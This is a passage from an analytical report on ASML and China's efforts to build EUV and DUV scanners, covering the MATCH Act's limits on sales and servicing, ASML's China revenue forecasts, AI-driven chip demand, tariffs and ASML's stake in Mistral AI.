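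The AI Futures Project reached that forecast by assuming that China will take as long as ASML and its customers did. In one version, it took the 23 years from the start of the Western EUV consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre chips in 2020 and added them to a Chinese start in 2015 or 2021, which gives 2038 or 2044. In the other, it judged the Shenzhen prototype to be about equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before commercial 5-nanometre production. That gives 2037 to 2039.

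Both versions rest on one company's history. They also assume a fixed pace, so they can't test Fouquet's claim that the pace depends on the export rules. China could go faster than ASML because it knows which approach worked. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin, and China can skip that step. It can also hire ASML's former staff, buy used parts and use AI to speed up some of the research. But it lacks suppliers and chipmakers as experienced as the ones ASML worked with.

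The prototype is the best evidence that Fouquet's estimate may be too long. In April 2025 he said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. By then, according to Reuters' sources, former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had completed a machine that generates EUV light. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. A working chip would still be an early step, as ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. The Chinese machine is many times larger than ASML's, and its builders have struggled to obtain optics like those of the German company Zeiss.

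Gilli and colleagues doubt that a captured EUV machine would enable China to build competitive ones, but they accept that it could speed up the study of individual parts and reveal some design choices. The Shenzhen team had access to salvaged parts, but its project also depended on former ASML engineers, whom an export ban on machines does not stop from changing jobs. Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without their knowledge.

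China is much closer to making its own DUV machines. Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters in July that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had started mass production of immersion scanners. The planned output is small for mass production, at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025. Potkin's source said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. According to Tom's Hardware, neither its speed nor its overlay is public.

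According to TrendForce, analysts at the bank UBS expect China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, but think it is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. The AI Futures Project does not expect Chinese DUV scanners to make 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Both forecasts could be right, because China could have plenty of scanners for ordinary chips by 2030 and still depend on ASML's for AI chips.

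### Would Chinese machines compete abroad?

Fouquet told TechCrunch in May 2026 that "no one is coming for us". The same month, he warned Reuters that tighter rules would speed up Chinese rivals. The two statements are consistent if the first is about the next few years and the second is about the 2030s. But the first still weakens the second, because the further away any rival is, the longer a ban would hold back Chinese chipmaking before it harmed the West.

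A good scanner is also not enough to win customers. The pseudonymous engineer @lithos_graphein (2026), who claims 30 years in the field, writes in *Lithography War* that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, yet Nikon can't get them into advanced factories. Tom's Hardware reports that Nikon sold 11 scanners of the most capable type in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. A Chinese newcomer would face the same difficulty outside China, along with buyers' worries about security and American pressure. It would have a better chance with customers who can't buy from ASML, or if its price were low enough to make up for slower printing.

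A Chinese scanner would also be within Western control for some time, because using it would require foreign supplies. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive film for immersion printing. The Japanese company Tokyo Electron had 89% of the market for the machines that coat and develop wafers in 2022, and three foreign-owned firms make over 80% of the lasers. Governments could limit the use of Chinese scanners by restricting these supplies. By Fouquet's reasoning, doing so would give China a reason to replace the foreign supplies too.

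The danger he describes is therefore real but distant, and it would hurt ASML's business before anyone's security. A Chinese scanner that succeeds in Southeast Asia takes sales from ASML immediately. It becomes a problem for AI policy only if it can make advanced chips for buyers whom Western governments want to exclude.

### Ending servicing

The MATCH Act would stop ASML from maintaining immersion scanners in Chinese-owned factories as well as from selling new ones. Supporters expect a quick effect, because without maintenance the machines already in China would print fewer wafers, with more errors. Servicing affects the whole fleet, while new sales add to it only marginally.

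@lithos_graphein estimates China's fleet at 350 immersion scanners, worth over $25 billion. If losing ASML's service reduced the fleet's output by a tenth (a hypothetical figure), China would lose the equivalent of 35 scanners. The 20 machines Aishengna plans for 2027 would not make up for that, even if each one matched ASML's.

@lithos_graphein opposes the cutoff and thinks it would give China's toolmakers what they most lack, access to ASML's machines and the data they produce. Once ASML left, Aishengna could take over the servicing and copy the machines part by part. The data would be even more valuable. Scanners generate it about their own operation, and ASML uses it to improve each new model, but the factories can't see it. The essay also argues that continued sales of some immersion scanners would block any Chinese rival "forever", since factories would have no reason to switch.

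The claim about copying parts is less convincing. China already owns the scanners, and Reuters reported that about 100 recent graduates in the Shenzhen project are taking apart and reassembling components from EUV and DUV machines. A cutoff would make this easier, because a factory that depends on ASML for repairs has good reason not to let a competitor open its scanners, and it would lose that reason once ASML's engineers left.

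The claim about data deserves more attention, because years of operating data from hundreds of scanners would give a rival some of the experience it can't get from the hardware alone. But the essay doesn't show that Aishengna could access or interpret the data without ASML's software and staff. "Forever" is also too strong, because Beijing can order factories to use Chinese scanners, and SMIC was testing one while ASML was still selling to China.

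Fouquet has also argued that ASML should keep servicing the machines to retain some control over them, TrendForce reported. Engineers who visit a factory regularly can see whether someone has moved or dismantled a scanner, and a company that supplies the parts can stop supplying them. This control is useful only if someone is prepared to use it. ASML earns money from every service contract, so governments would have to decide when it should withdraw. They have already restricted part of the work. Peter Wennink, Fouquet's predecessor, said ASML could service most of its machines in China but could not use American spare parts that fall under export controls.

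## China sales, AI demand, tariffs and the stake in Mistral

ASML expects to earn about €9 billion from China in 2026, so Fouquet has a large financial interest in the rules he criticises. The cost of a wider ban to the company depends on how much China would otherwise have bought, which ASML has underestimated two years in a row, and on whether customers elsewhere would buy the machines instead.

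### China's share of sales

ASML's regional breakdowns of past sales cover only machines, while its forecasts for China usually cover all sales, including servicing and upgrades. China accounts for a smaller share of all sales than of machine sales, so comparing a past figure with a forecast makes the fall in its share look steeper than it is.

| Period | China's share | Measured against | Approximate value |
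|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 49% | Machine sales | €1.9 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | Machine sales | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | Machine sales | €8.1 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 20% | All sales | €8.9 billion |

ASML attributes the surge of 2023 and 2024 to old orders. According to heise's *Lithography systems*, the company said it had "underserved" China before 2022, which left a large backlog. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed new factories, ASML had machines available to fill the Chinese orders. China's share then rose because ASML was selling more there and less elsewhere.

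Chinese chipmakers also had a reason to stockpile, since each new export rule suggested that another might follow. Dassen, the finance chief, dismissed concerns about stockpiling in October 2025, according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether chipmakers are stockpiling, because a factory that buys a scanner a year early and puts it to work looks much like one that needed it at the time.

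In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's machine sales to China rose 109% from the previous quarter, and China's share of its machine sales rose from 14% to 23%, according to 愛傳媒's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026). Sales to China went from about €0.9 billion to €1.9 billion. A rush to buy before the MATCH Act passes probably explains few of the machines that arrived by September, because the bill was introduced in April and chipmakers tend to order scanners many months ahead. China's share also jumped a year earlier, before the bill existed. TrendForce reported a rise from 27% to 42% between the second and third quarters of 2025.

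Dassen gave a more ordinary explanation in July, saying that most of the extra Chinese demand came from logic chip makers that were mainly serving customers inside China.

### Forecasts of a return to normal

In October 2024 Dassen predicted that China's share of sales would fall back to around 20% in 2025. ASML (2024) expected total sales of €30 billion to €35 billion that year, which implied roughly €6.5 billion from China.

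ASML (2026) reported total sales of €32.7 billion, close to the middle of the forecast range. Chinese customers spent about €8.1 billion on machines alone, or 25% of all sales. IO+ reports that ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which would bring China's share to between 27% and 29%. China bought about €2.5 billion more than the forecast implied, and the total was close to the forecast only because the rest of the world bought about €2.5 billion less.

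A year later, Fouquet similarly expected Chinese demand to "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). At the start of 2026, ASML again expected China to make up about 20% of sales, then worth €7 billion to €8 billion. The percentage has not changed since, but ASML (2026) noted in July that its total sales forecast had risen. At 20% of the latest forecast, sales to China would be about €9 billion, nearly as much as in 2025.

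The share has therefore fallen much as Fouquet predicted, but mainly because sales elsewhere grew. The large drop in Chinese demand has not happened. To reach 20% for the whole year, China would have to average about 25% or more of machine sales across the first and last quarters, so ASML seems to expect strong Chinese sales at the end of the year. Fouquet no longer predicts a decline. In October he said new Chinese factories would support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

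These errors affect the argument over export rules, because a member of Congress who trusted the 2024 forecast would have expected Chinese purchases to shrink by about a third without any new law. Supporters of tighter rules can fairly say that waiting for sales to return to normal has let China add far more scanners than ASML forecast.

### What the MATCH Act could cost

JPMorgan estimates that the bill's limits on sales and servicing would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. If China would still make up a fifth of sales that year without the bill, the cut would equal half of ASML's Chinese revenue. The loss in China could be larger if ASML sold some of the machines elsewhere.

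The higher figure that IO+ reports, up to $9 billion of sales at risk, comes from the Dutch business newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. That is close to everything ASML sells in China in a year, so the company would lose that much only if the whole market closed and no other customer bought the machines. The bill would leave some of that market open, including foreign-owned factories, so $9 billion is best read as an upper limit.

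Chinese retaliation could add to either estimate. According to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. China could therefore punish ASML for obeying American law. ASML also relies on Chinese rare earths for critical components, as TrendForce noted in 2025 when Beijing tightened its controls on those materials.

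Sales to other customers would reduce the cost of a ban to ASML. When the bill came up at a shareholder meeting in April, Dassen replied that the world would still need the chipmaking capacity and that someone else would have to build it (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML Determined Not to Become Chip Industry Bottleneck*). ASML plans to raise its output of immersion scanners from about 130 in 2026 to about 170 in 2027. If a ban removed 40 Chinese orders, ASML could cancel that expansion and still make about 130 scanners a year, so it would lose growth without leaving factories idle.

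Dassen's reply holds only while scanners are scarce. If chipmakers in Taiwan or Korea don't need more immersion machines, they won't buy the ones that Chinese factories can't have. Sales to China made up for weak demand elsewhere in 2025, and in another weak year a ban would cost ASML much more than it would during a shortage.

In April ASML (2026) said its sales forecast for the year, then €36 billion to €40 billion, could cover the possible outcomes of the export-control discussions. That suggests management did not expect sales to collapse suddenly in 2026, though a ban would have most of its effect later.

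### Why Fouquet expects AI demand to outweigh the loss

Fouquet told Sterling in May 2026 that AI demand was so strong that "we will be in a supply-limited market for quite a while". He expected sporadic bottlenecks along the supply chain and said the chip market could reach $1.5 trillion by 2030. That would require growth of about 13% a year from roughly $800 billion in 2025. Some of the growth could come from higher prices, particularly for memory, which would not require more scanners.

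AI also increases the amount of lithography per chip, because the newest processors and memory need more EUV and advanced immersion exposures. ASML can therefore sell more machines even if the number of wafers stays the same. In July Fouquet expected revenue from memory makers to grow by 75% in 2026 and revenue from makers of advanced logic chips by about 25%.

ASML has raised its forecast for 2026 sales three times, from €34–39 billion in January to €44–45 billion in October. The increase over 2025 would be €11–12 billion, more than all of ASML's sales to China. As recently as October 2025, ASML described €44–60 billion as its sales opportunity for 2030.

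By July ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028. In October it said its planned output would fall short of demand in both years, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026). Some customers have expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030, but Nordqvist (2026) notes in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that these are not completed sales.

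Investors were less confident. ASML's shares fell 3.94% on the day it announced record quarterly sales, almost exactly in line with other chip shares, according to 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). The Philadelphia index of chip stocks was by then more than 11% below its high of 6 October. The index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors worried about how companies would finance AI spending and whether it would pay off.

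ASML no longer publishes quarterly bookings, but its accounts show how much customers have paid for machines and services it has yet to deliver. 虎嗅网 reported that this sum rose from €3.37 billion at the start of 2026 to €9.3 billion in October. Customers that have paid deposits are less likely to cancel than those that have only shared forecasts, so the increase is good evidence of real demand for the next year or two.

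These orders are weaker evidence about 2028 and later. Chipmakers are placing them because their own customers have signed long-term agreements, which depend on data-centre companies' ability to pay. The deposits also predate most of the fall in share prices. ASML's orders can change quickly. It booked €2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024 and €13.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and orders could drop just as fast if the companies paying for AI ran short of money.

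### DeepSeek and cheaper AI

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Fouquet said that cheaper AI would lead to more applications, and so to more demand for chips over time.

His reply holds under one condition:

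chip time needed = number of uses × chip time per use

Demand for chips grows only if use rises by a larger factor than the chip time per use falls. If people use an AI service a million times a day and each use takes ten seconds on one chip, the service needs 10 million chip-seconds a day. If a more efficient model then cuts each use to one second, use must grow more than tenfold for demand to rise. Demand halves if use grows to 5 million a day and doubles if it grows to 20 million.

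Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. It does not always occur. More efficient lighting, for example, can reduce a household's electricity bill because people want only so much light. Whether AI is more like coal or household lighting depends on how many tasks become worth doing with it as the price falls.

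Demand since then fits Fouquet's prediction. ASML's sales were about €28 billion in 2024, and its forecast for 2026 is more than 50% higher. 虎嗅网 attributes part of the increase to the mechanism he described, a surge in the use of AI agents that has left too few chips for running models.

But the sales figures don't prove that lower costs caused the growth. Companies have also bought chips to train larger models, which they might have done at any price. And chipmakers buy scanners based on the AI use they expect in later years, so ASML will have sold the machines even if chipmakers have overestimated that use. Fouquet was right that DeepSeek would not reduce demand for lithography in the following two years. In late 2026, investors worried about whether AI use had grown fast enough to justify the investment.

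### Tariffs

In 2025 Fouquet was more worried about trade policy than about AI. In May Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on European goods, then paused it two days later. Around the same time the Dutch foreign minister visited Beijing, partly to discuss the export rules, and in early June the Dutch government collapsed. "A large part of it is still out of our hands," Fouquet said in an interview summarised in OODA Loop's *How the Maker of the ‘Most Complex Machine Humans Ever Created’ Is …*.

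A 50% tariff would have added $200 million to the price of a $400 million machine. The importer pays the tariff, so it would have immediately made factories in the United States more expensive, contrary to the administration's aim of bringing chipmaking home. American chipmakers had no other supplier of EUV machines, which would have helped ASML pass the cost on to them. The greater danger was that customers unsure of their costs would postpone new factories.

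In July 2025 Fouquet withdrew his forecast that sales would grow in 2026, blaming trade disputes and global tensions, and ASML's shares fell 11%, according to The Edge Singapore. Later that month the United States and the EU agreed on a 15% tariff ceiling for most European goods. By October Fouquet expected 2026 sales to at least match those of 2025, and they are now on course to be about 36% higher.

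Fouquet's caution was reasonable in July, since nobody knew what the tariff would be. But he withdrew a growth forecast shortly before ASML's fastest growth since he became chief executive, which is a reason to treat his longer-term forecasts with care. The tariff risk also remains, as 葉 reports that European governments were again preparing for new American tariffs in December 2026.

### The stake in Mistral

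In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models. ASML led the funding round and received about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. The investment equaled about 14% of ASML's profit for the year.

ASML (2025) gave mainly technical reasons for its stake in Mistral. A scanner's speed and precision depend increasingly on software, as do the tools that inspect its output. Dassen said Mistral was recognised for the quality of its models, particularly for writing code. ASML wants to use them to improve its machines and develop new ones faster. Dassen added that the stake would bring the company closer to the AI world.

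These are good reasons to use AI, but they don't explain why ASML needed to own part of the supplier. It could have bought the same services under an ordinary contract and changed supplier if a competitor offered a better model. ASML's investment in Zeiss was easier to justify, because only Zeiss can make the mirrors for EUV machines. Mistral has many competitors, several of them with stronger models and far more money. A shareholder could reasonably have preferred that ASML invest the €1.3 billion in lithography, where it has no equal and can't meet demand.

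The stake can still be worthwhile if working closely with Mistral lets ASML adapt models to confidential data it would not want to give an American company. ASML has not published results that show whether this is happening.

The investment also fits Fouquet's view of how Europe should approach AI. In a Bloomberg Television interview, *ASML CEO on AI Demand, Data Centers in Space and Musk's Terafab* (2026), he called Europe "quite behind" the United States and China. In his view, Europe should first build AI applications and products for its own large market, then design chips, and only then manufacture them. He said the United States buys 80% of the world's advanced chips, so most of the output of a 2-nanometre factory in Europe would probably go there.

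In the Financial Times' *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies*, Fouquet also argued that rules favouring European products achieve little because "you have got to have something to buy from". Only about 1% of ASML's sales are in Europe and about 80% are in Asia, which he said leaves the company exposed. IO+ reports that analysts similarly think ASML will remain open to pressure from Washington and Beijing until Europe has its own market for advanced chips.

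A new European factory would also buy ASML's machines, so Fouquet is not simply promoting his own products here. But he told the Financial Times that building a factory in Europe takes about four years. If Europe waits for demand before it starts, as he suggests, it will depend on foreign factories for at least that long, and being a good customer does not guarantee supply. The Bloomberg interview began with a US decision to impose export controls on the models of the American AI company Anthropic. The controls had affected European users despite the size of their market.

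ASML's interest is clearer on regulation. In May 2026 Fouquet told Sterling that the EU should scrap or revamp its AI Act. The same month he and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of five other companies in signing an opinion piece, published by ASML (2026), that called for simpler digital rules and warned Europe not to "regulate ahead of innovation". ASML owns about a ninth of Mistral, so it would profit from lighter rules on companies that develop AI models. Fouquet wants to make more investments of this kind, and any in AI companies would increase ASML's interest in how Europe regulates AI.
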